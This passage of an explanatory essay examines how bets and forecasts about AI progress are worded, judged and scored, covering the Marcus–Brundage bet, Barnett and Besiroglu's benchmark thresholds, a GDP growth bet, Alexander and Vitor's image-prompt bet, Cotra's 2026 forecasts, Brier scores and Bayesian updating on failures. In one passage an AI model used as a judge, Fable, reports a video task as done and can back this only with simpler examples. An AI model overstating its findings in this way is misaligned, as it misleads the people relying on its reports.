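8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus had proposed most of these tasks in earlier essays. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on robot hardware. They describe four of the ten tasks as ones ordinary adults can do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least two of the hardest four to win.

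A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide, using broad discretion and taking months if necessary. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring to each task is fine. The panel can also credit AI with a task that nobody has bothered to make it do, if that would have been feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

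This allowance keeps Brundage from losing merely because a task has no commercial value. It also makes the bet hard to test, because trying all ten tasks at the full allowance would cost $10 million in computing alone, and only $22,000 is at stake. The judges will probably have to estimate what AI could have done from what other people have used it for.

Marcus and Brundage later amended the terms to require that the biographies and obituaries match those in the *New York Times* for length and quality. Litt had also raised concerns about the proof task and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had formulated it. The revised task covers only proofs that use theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics or covered by a limited amount of extra reading. The AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, so a system that translated 95% of proofs correctly would pass only 36% of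 the time. The amended terms leave the exact reading limit to be announced and give the judges the final decision.

If AI manages eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. With these stakes, Brundage breaks even if the probability of AI managing eight tasks is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Readers can infer only that Marcus thinks the probability is below 91%, and he and Brundage asked readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

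Even as evidence of Brundage's confidence, the bet is weaker than it looks, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he chooses the charity. Suppose he would have donated the money anyway and thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him $200. The break-even probability is still 91%, but small side benefits can now change it a lot. If he also valued the public attention at $500, he would expect to come out ahead at any probability of winning above 68%.

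Other forecasters were far less confident than the odds suggest. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The bet is still open in December 2026. Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and maybe none had solved any. Taylor agreed that no system had solved four, but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Both were checking a prediction about a single system, which is stricter than the bet.

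These counts are also a year old, and AI has advanced a lot since. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) links to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is under way. The panel could count that result towards the discovery task or decide that it is mathematics and not science. Marcus hasn't changed his mind about the deadline. He told a conference in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027 (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*).

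### Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmark thresholds

A list of measurable thresholds leaves much less for a panel to judge. In 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, disagreed and listed seven events. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour with a 2030 deadline.

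Each event had detailed criteria. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a program had to pass every test case, and only the model's first answer counted. Results did not count if the test examples had been in the training data. The dishwashing robot needed an error rate below 1%, but a dispute would be settled by asking the paper or video's lead author whether the system qualified. This was convenient, but it gave the decision to someone with an obvious interest in the answer.

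One person took the 2026 bet, at $500 each, and another took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. Barnett soon decided the terms were poor for his side.

| Event | What Barnett later concluded |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOPs, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion | The existing growth in compute would have been enough |
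| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on APPS competition problems | Incorrect programs could pass the test cases |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

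Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and looked through the problems himself only after Google's Minerva scored about 50%. He also admitted that he had adjusted for inflation carelessly, and said writing good concrete bets about AI timelines was "really damn hard".

The pass mark of two events out of seven made things worse for them. If each event had only a 20% chance of happening, independently of the others, at least two would happen 42% of the time. The real events were not independent, because progress in AI tends to affect several benchmarks at once, but seven events still gave them many chances to be wrong.

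Barnett conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu followed in December, more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett did not think he had lost yet, but he expected to and didn't want to win on a technicality. He had described one such technicality in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, where he said that people might stop publishing results on the benchmarks. The criteria for the test scores required a public document, so models could have passed the thresholds without counting. Models passed 90% on MATH and reached the Olympiad gold standard before the end of 2025, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the bet even if they hadn't conceded.

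### The 2026 growth bet

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would soon produce explosive economic growth. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The break-even probability is 20%, which suggests that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll.

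The bet depends on one data series, real US GDP per person, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter. If *y* is that figure, MacAskill's side wins if this holds for any quarter *Q* up to the end of 2033:

$$\frac{y_Q}{\max_{s \le Q-4}\, y_s} - 1 \ge 0.15$$

The denominator is the highest figure recorded a year or more before *Q*, so a rebound from a recession does not count. If GDP per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown 17.6% over the year but is no higher than its old peak.

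The two sides planned for several other problems:

- They will count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.
- If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the BEA's third estimate.
- Once they have settled the bet, later revisions won't reopen it.
- They will adjust the payments for inflation.
- If the BEA abandons the series or they disagree about the result, a neutral arbiter will decide.

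The arbiter clause is the weakest because the two sides have not named an arbiter and may have to agree on one during a dispute. They also put no money in escrow and rely on each other's reputations.

If GDP per person grew by 10% every year for seven years, it would nearly double, but MacAskill's side would still lose because the threshold is 15%. A loss would be weak evidence about what AI can do. Moll and Imas, for example, are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

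## Judging the outputs and declaring a result

The 2022 bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor had a deadline, a pass mark and a named judge, yet people argued for almost three years about whether Alexander had already won. They argued mostly about small details of the pictures, such as exactly where a bell was hanging.

### The terms and the verdicts

Alexander began with a simpler offer in the comments of Astral Codex Ten. He would bet $100 that before 2025 an AI could draw a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Vitor wanted three successes out of five prompts, in different styles and with different ways of combining the parts. They agreed on these:

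1. Stained glass: the woman, the raven and the key
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model that either bettor could access and have it draw ten pictures for each prompt. He would win if at least three prompts each had a picture that was correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed, Gwern would judge, and they named a reserve in case Gwern refused. If they couldn't access the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations, and nobody would pay unless they agreed on a winner.

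A reader soon asked what would happen if a model's image matched an unintended but grammatical reading of the prompt, with the top hat on the man or the lipstick on the astronaut. The terms did not cover this.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history of the verdicts. Two came from Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI outputs and had no role in setting the original terms.

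| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, unofficially | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

### Imagen and the premature claim

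Google had not released Imagen to the public, and Alexander needed three months to persuade someone at the company to run his prompts. He then announced in Astral Codex Ten that Imagen had passed on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. PARTI, another Google model, passed on two prompts and drew a correct picture for a third on its eleventh attempt, but the limit was ten.

Imagen wouldn't generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead. Alexander argued that this made the farmer harder to draw, since the figure had to look like both a robot and a farmer, and he accepted a robot in a little hat. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, rejecting its farmer for standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. Alexander wrote in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to allow robots. If so, they agreed after making the bet, because the June 2022 terms don't mention robots and Alexander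 said in September 2022 that the change wasn't part of the original bet.

Surge AI asked ten of its raters whether each picture matched its prompt.

| Prompt | Verdict on the best picture | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9 of 10 accepted it | Not clearly an oil painting or a factory |
| Llama | 5 of 10 accepted it | The "bell" looked like a globe, perhaps one the robot was holding |
| Farmer | Failed | No farmer, no cathedral interior, and mostly orange balls |
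| Raven | Failed | Not on the shoulder, and no key in its mouth |
| Fox | Failed | No visible lipstick |

In another llama picture, the raters objected that the bell was on the animal's rump, not its tail. Even if the tied vote on the llama had counted as a pass, Imagen would have passed only two prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, according to *Edwin Chen*, a page named after the head of Surge AI in an unofficial archive of Alexander's blog.

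Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the published guesses for the fox picture mentioned lipstick, and two of the three described the fox as standing on the astronaut's hand. In the guesses for the llama, the bell was around its neck or on its snout. For the cat prompt, people described a stage or a striped background instead of a factory, although nine out of ten raters had accepted the best cat picture when they could see the prompt.

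People who know what a picture should contain seem more likely to find it there. But asking people to guess what it should contain is too strict a test to settle a bet, because they leave out details that they noticed but thought unimportant.

Another 20 raters compared Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E, without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two. This comparison couldn't decide the bet, because raters could prefer a picture that still didn't match the prompt, but it makes the gap between the models look much smaller than Alexander's scores of 3 and 0 did.

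Vitor did not concede either. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, someone introducing themselves as Vitor wrote that taking the best of ten pictures made the AI's job too easy, and that they had realised this shortly after making the bet but would not withdraw over it. The objection is fair, since the extra attempts help a weak model a lot. It is more credible because Vitor still treated the agreed terms as binding.

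### DALL-E 3 and the Metaculus question

Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported a second round of ratings in which five raters judged ten pictures for each prompt from each model. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right nine times and the farmer twice, but failed every time on the fox, the llama and the raven.

DALL-E 3 therefore drew 11 correct pictures out of 50. With ten attempts per prompt, a 22% success rate on every prompt would almost certainly have been enough to win the bet. DALL-E 3 fell short because nine of its 11 successes were on one prompt. When prompts differ this much in difficulty, a model's average success rate is a poor predictor of whether it will pass.

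The closest failures were two pictures of the fox. Surge AI asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. A description of one picture mentioned red lipstick but said the fox was floating in front of the astronaut. A description of the other said the astronaut was holding the fox, but that the fox had what looked like a cherry coming out of its mouth. A pass on either picture would have given DALL-E 3 the third prompt it needed, so these descriptions make a strict verdict easier to defend.

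Other people had staked money or reputation on that verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether this would happen "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast from 85 forecasters was 90%, but the question resolved No. Alexander gives a figure of 62% for prediction-market users, probably from a different market on the same event. Some of those users were furious with Chen.

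The wording made it clear who would decide, but it meant that people had to forecast Chen's standards as well as the models' abilities. A forecaster who was 95% sure that some model would draw pictures most people would accept, and 80% sure that Chen would then accept them too, should have forecast 76%. Forecasters had some evidence about Chen's standards, because the question opened three months after his raters had turned down two of Alexander's three claimed successes. Still, events with a 90% forecast should fail to happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecasters were careless.

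### GPT-4o and the final ruling

A reader claimed that one of Google's newer models had passed the test in September 2024. The reader had not posted the pictures and could not remember all the details, so nobody could check the claim. Alexander graded a different set of Imagen 3 pictures from December and passed the cat, the farmer and the llama. He failed the raven because the picture was not stained glass, and the fox because it had no lipstick. Another reader tried Imagen 3 and thought it got everything right except the raven.

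Three passes would have been enough to win the bet, but Alexander could not reach Chen to confirm them and decided to wait for the deadline. If the deadline had been the end of 2024, as in his first offer, the bet would have depended on these unofficial gradings.

On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o passed on all five prompts at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and was "willing to call the ball 'red' because of the overall yellow tint". Some readers of Astral Codex Ten still thought the ball was orange, and one thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. But even if the two disputed images, the farmer and the cat, had failed, GPT-4o would have passed on three prompts. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, also accepted that Alexander had a strong claim to have won on the specifics of the bet.

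A more serious worry was contamination, because people had been discussing the same five prompts in public for three years. One reader suggested a new prompt, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that the models did about as well on other prompts of similar difficulty. This is reassuring, but it was an informal check by the winner. Another reader pointed out that the terms could have required the judge to write comparable new prompts for the final test.

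### Checking facts against the original record

Some details changed as people retold the story.

| Detail | Later account | Original record |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $3,000 | $100 |
| Deadline | Before 2025 | 1 June 2025 |
| Attempts per prompt | Five | Ten |
| Release of GPT-4o's image generator | May 2025 | 25 March 2025 |

The $3,000 figure comes from Surge AI's 2022 article, but the bet's terms specify $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for $100 when the bet ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* gives the wrong deadline, which matches Alexander's first offer rather than the final terms. The reply about other prompts gives the wrong number of attempts.

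Alexander's 2025 post dates GPT-4o to May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. OpenAI had announced the model itself in May 2024 and took more than ten months to release its image generator (Willison, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025).

None of these errors affected the result, but a wrong deadline or number of attempts could easily decide a closer bet. Both sides should keep a dated copy of the terms and give it to every judge. They should also keep every picture, including the failures, with the exact prompt and the model's name.

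### A fairer way to judge the pictures

Someone with a stake in the outcome should be able to ask for a ruling but not announce one. Alexander had money and a public reputation at stake when he graded Imagen, and he gave it the benefit of the doubt on the farmer, though he may well have done so in good faith. The terms named Gwern to settle this kind of disagreement, so an early ruling from him could have avoided the public retraction.

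The raters should not know which model made a picture or which side it would help. They should answer a separate question about each element, worded so that it doesn't reveal the expected answer. For the fox prompt, the questions might be:

| Element | Question for the rater | Answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Style | What kind of picture is this? | A 3D render |
| Setting | Where does the scene take place? | In space |
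| Action | What is the astronaut doing with the fox? | Holding it |
| Lipstick | Who, if anyone, is wearing lipstick? | The fox, and only the fox |

These questions avoid the main weakness of the guessing test, since a rater can't omit the lipstick as an unimportant detail. The last question also tests attribute binding directly. The terms should settle ambiguous readings in advance, as this table does by requiring the lipstick to be on the fox.

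The two sides also have to decide how to combine the raters' answers. Suppose ten people judge a picture for the cat prompt. Three say the man isn't looking at the cat, and three others say the background isn't a factory. Seven raters accept each of these elements, so the picture passes if a majority decides each element separately. But only four raters accept the whole picture, so it fails if a majority has to accept everything. Surge AI's raters had both objections to the Imagen cat pictures, so such a split could easily happen in a real bet.

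### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

Judging becomes hard when the tasks are broader than a picture, as Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show. In January, Cotra published five pairs of tasks in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. The table shows how Cotra judged them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

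| Area | Task at 80% | August | Task at 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
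| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was the easiest to judge, because several AI systems had perfect scores. The Pokémon forecast took more interpretation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in about 112,000 steps over several months, and Anthropic's Fable model later finished another in about 50 hours. Cotra thought 50 hours was not far from what a ten-year-old would need, and that Fable had used much less computation than a child's brain would. Someone who compared the number of moves might have reached a different verdict.

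The two AI models that helped with the scoring, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, didn't always agree. Fable judged that an AI had probably already organised a children's party without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the outcome unclear, partly because an AI might manage the task if someone spent enough on the software around it.

Fable also judged at first that AI had made the four-minute video. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI judges can save a lot of searching, but someone has to check the evidence behind their verdicts, as with human judges.

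For the visual novel, both models cited games that their makers advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had contributed more than the single paragraph the forecast allowed, but thought AI could probably meet the strict condition with good software around it.

The most interesting dispute was over the forecast that AI would write a publishable journal paper from scratch. By August, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. But read literally, the forecast also required the writing to be good enough, and several people told Cotra that AI agents could not explain their research well enough. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the threshold beaten in spirit.

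The standard for Slay the Spire 2 had also changed slightly, from a top player in January to a top player with 50 hours of practice in August. AI agents were still far below both standards, so the change made no difference.

The forecasts run until the end of 31 December 2026, so the verdicts of "not done" were provisional. A task that AI has already managed stays done. (Cotra's August post uses "falsified" for tasks that AI had managed, even though managing a task with an 80% forecast counts in the forecast's favour.)

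Numerical forecasts can need judgement too. For 2025, Cotra predicted that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. A friend of Cotra's thought the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion. Cotra had probably multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion. Much of the apparent error may therefore have come from the starting figure in the question.

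### Scoring the probabilities

Once a judge has decided what happened, the Brier score measures how close the forecasts were. For *n* yes-or-no forecasts, it is:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For questions with several options, researchers use another version that adds up the squared errors over all the options and can reach 2. Because the event didn't happen, the 90% forecast on Metaculus scores 0.81, while a forecast of 62% would score 0.38.

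The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *r*, the expected score is:

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2$$

The expected score is lowest when *r* = *q*. A forecaster who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%.

Each of Cotra's ten forecasts gives either an 80% or a 20% probability that AI will manage a task. A forecast scores 0.04 if the more likely outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If all the probabilities are right, the expected average score is 0.16, which corresponds to two misses out of ten.

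If the six clearer cases end the year as they stood in August, each will score 0.04, and the total will depend on the party, the video, the visual novel and the journal paper.

| Ruling on the four doubtful tasks | Misses out of ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Party, video and visual novel done, paper not done | 0 | 0.04 |
| Video, visual novel and paper done, party not done | 2 | 0.16 |
| Visual novel and paper done, party and video not done | 3 | 0.22 |
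| Paper done, other three not done | 4 | 0.28 |

The third row is closest to Cotra's view in August. Depending on how the judge rules on four tasks, the same ten probabilities could look almost perfect or slightly worse than saying 50% every time. A published score should therefore come with the ruling on each task, so that readers who disagree with a ruling can recalculate the score.

The score also doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower than expected. Cotra's probabilities imply AI would manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. In the third row, AI had managed four by mid-August, when a steady pace would have given about three. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, even though two of the misses in that row were tasks AI had not yet managed.

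Adding easy questions can improve a forecaster's average score even if the forecaster is no better at predicting. In January Cotra also gave probabilities for four extreme events by the end of 2026, ranging from 10% for nearly full automation of AI research to 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. If none of them happens, they will add almost nothing to the total error, and including them in the third row would lower its score from 0.22 to 0.16. Two forecasters' Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions and the same judge resolved them.

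## Deciding what a failure says about scaling

Whether an AI model's failure at a task means that scaling has failed too, as critics often conclude, depends on which claim about scaling they mean. In June 2022 DALL-E 2 passed none of the five prompts in Alexander and Vitor's bet. That result could not refute a scaling law for loss, because only a measured loss can do that. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes scaling laws as being about smooth improvement at language modelling itself.

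A failure can refute a forecast about the task only after the deadline, and Alexander had three years left. A forecast that gives a probability is harder to refute, because even good forecasters are sometimes wrong.

The scaling hypothesis is even harder to test. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) states it as the claim that bigger models and more data bring predictable gains on a growing range of tasks, but this claim doesn't specify a task or a date. A failure counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that it gave people reason to expect success on that task by that time.

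### Marcus's prompts and Alexander's retests

When Alexander explained why he had taken the image bet, he pointed to what had happened to Marcus's earlier examples of AI failure. In January 2020, Marcus used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to test the empiricist idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with almost no built-in knowledge of language. It wrote fluently but made absurd mistakes. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and argued for investing in other approaches.

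In June 2022 Alexander put nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. *My Bet* gives the results:

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Newer GPT-3 | Alexander's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus one more | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub | In a tower in England | In a purse | Wrong |
| A water bottle breaks | Drops of beer remain | A third of a litre remains | Wrong |
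| Drinking hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it | You probably die | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | Cramp | Bleeding | Unsure |
| Language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek | Right |
| Language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish | Unsure |
| Language of someone from Hamburg | English | German | Right |

The newer model therefore got between five and seven right. Alexander also tried similar prompts to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had.

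Alexander thought the prompts caused some of the remaining failures. An American who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess for someone from Trenton. When he asked for the person's most likely first language instead, GPT-3 answered English. *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong post, had similarly reported that GPT-3 handled Marcus's old GPT-2 examples well when the prompt presented them as questions to Stephen Hawking. A failure on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But Alexander reworded only the prompts that the model had failed, so his rewording could only improve its results.

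He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. Newer models seemed to fix each of Marcus's examples within a year or two, which would be unexpected if the examples marked a permanent limit. But Alexander noted that someone could improve ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, until it stopped making some particular mistake, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence. He suspected that Marcus was wrong but said his own post didn't prove it.

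The retests can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training, although the post's full title credits size with fixing the mistakes. Marcus identified the newer GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The extra training could explain much of the improvement on prompts whose main difficulty was working out what the questioner wanted.

### The general weakness and the missing backsliding

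In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he cared about whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing, rather than whether a later model passed "the specific strings" that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had tried. They had listed problems with biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking people and objects, and non sequiturs. Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" in these and thought newer models had just absorbed more text.

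In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) shows how to look for a general weakness by rewording a question. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. Davis reworded the question several times, and GPT-3 replied once that the cow would come back on Judgment Day and another time that a vet might revive it with a defibrillator. But when Davis asked *whether* the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 said no. It could answer correctly about death, then, and seems to have gone wrong when the question assumed something false. Davis admits to picking the examples somewhat for failure, so they can't show how common the problem was, but a set of rewordings gives much better evidence of its cause than one prompt does.

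Davis also objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts that an earlier model had failed, so he could find improvement but not backsliding. This method can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of getting any prompt right. On 100 prompts, it fails about 50. Someone who retests only those 50 will see about 25 pass, as if half the flaws had gone, but will miss the roughly 25 originally passed prompts that would fail if retested.

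With only six retested prompts, this unchanged model would pass at least four about 34% of the time. This could happen in practice because GPT-3's answers varied a lot. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) shows that the original GPT-3 had already passed at least two of Alexander's six prompts with different sampling settings. In one answer, the table was taken apart to get it through the door, and in the other, a cigarette butt got stuck in the lemonade.

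To check for backsliding, Davis and Marcus reran the whole set. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, report the totals:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They did find backsliding. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain. In 2022, it answered five. They also found that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that mostly doesn't show up in their strict grades.

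The grading made a difference on Alexander's six prompts too. Davis and Marcus got their own fresh answers, so the outputs were not identical.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 in 2020 | Alexander's grade in 2022 | Davis and Marcus's grade in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Right | Flawed |
| A table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Right | Success |
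| A lawyer with a stained suit | Goes to court in a bathing suit | Half right | Failure |
| A present for Jack, who has a top | Another top | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Drifts off to a cremation association | Right | Success |

If a flawed answer earns half a point, Davis and Marcus's total is 3.5, one point below Alexander's.

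The rise from 45% to 50% is weak evidence either way. Even if every test were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The 2020 tests mostly ran each prompt at two settings, while the 2022 tests used one. Marcus and Davis also built the original prompts to be hard, and dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. In 2020 they called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress, but two years later they used it in roughly that way themselves. Davis's objection to Alexander's selection still stands, but we can't tell from the rerun how much general progress there had been.

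### The five-year-old and GPT-4

Alexander also asked a five-year-old the same questions. The child scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%, consistent with scores of 11 and 9.5 on the 15 prompts. He argued that young children reason worse than adults even though they aren't missing any part of the brain, so silly mistakes don't show that a system is missing some special component for modelling the world.

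This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single absurd answer proves such a component is missing, since they would have to say the same of the child. But it is very weak evidence about GPT-3. It involved one child and a gap of a question and a half, and Alexander was both experimenter and judge. The prompts were ones that earlier GPT models had failed, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Two systems can also get the same total for different reasons. More importantly, five-year-olds grow into adults who can answer these questions, whereas it was still in dispute whether language models would improve in the same way.

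When GPT-4 came out in 2023, a LessWrong user gave it the 15 prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered all of them correctly. The prompts had been online for up to three years by then, so GPT-4 might have memorised the answers. But another reader tried a couple of reworded versions and GPT-4 did just as well, which makes simple memorisation less likely. The perfect score is good evidence that these particular mistakes did not reflect a limit of large language models. However, the prompts were all former failures, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 had become worse at other tasks.

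Marcus had offered to bet Alexander that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would still find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. A test can't help decide between two sides that predict the same result. But Marcus's claim about *kinds* of problem implies a prediction they might disagree about. If those kinds stay hard, someone should be able to write a benchmark of them, with new items each year, that successive models keep failing.

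### How far one failure should move an opinion

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed to have proof. He said that the failures were evidence for considering alternatives, and he put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, remarked that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. In the same exchange, the psychologist Steven Pinker described Marcus and Davis's tests as scientific probes of whether human language works like GPT-3, not as bets that their case depended on.

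If failures are evidence, Bayes' rule gives their weight. Suppose that someone is 60% confident in the scaling hypothesis (*S*) and 40% confident in its rival, that current methods lack something essential. A large new model is about to attempt a task. If *S* is true, success has a probability of 80%, and if the rival is true, 30%. The model fails. Failure had a probability of 20% under *S* and 70% under the rival, so:

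$$P(S \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.40} = 0.30$$

One failure has cut confidence in half. The result depends far more on the two predictions than on how embarrassing the mistake was, as these variations show:

| Situation | Chance of failure if *S* is true | Chance of failure if the rival is true | Confidence in *S* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
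| The example above | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| *S* gave success only a 40% chance by this date | 60% | 70% | 56% |
| A bad prompt or judge spoils a quarter of successes | 40% | 78% | 44% |
| Two independent failures like the first | 4% | 49% | 11% |
| A small, early model that few people expected to pass | 90% | 95% | 59% |

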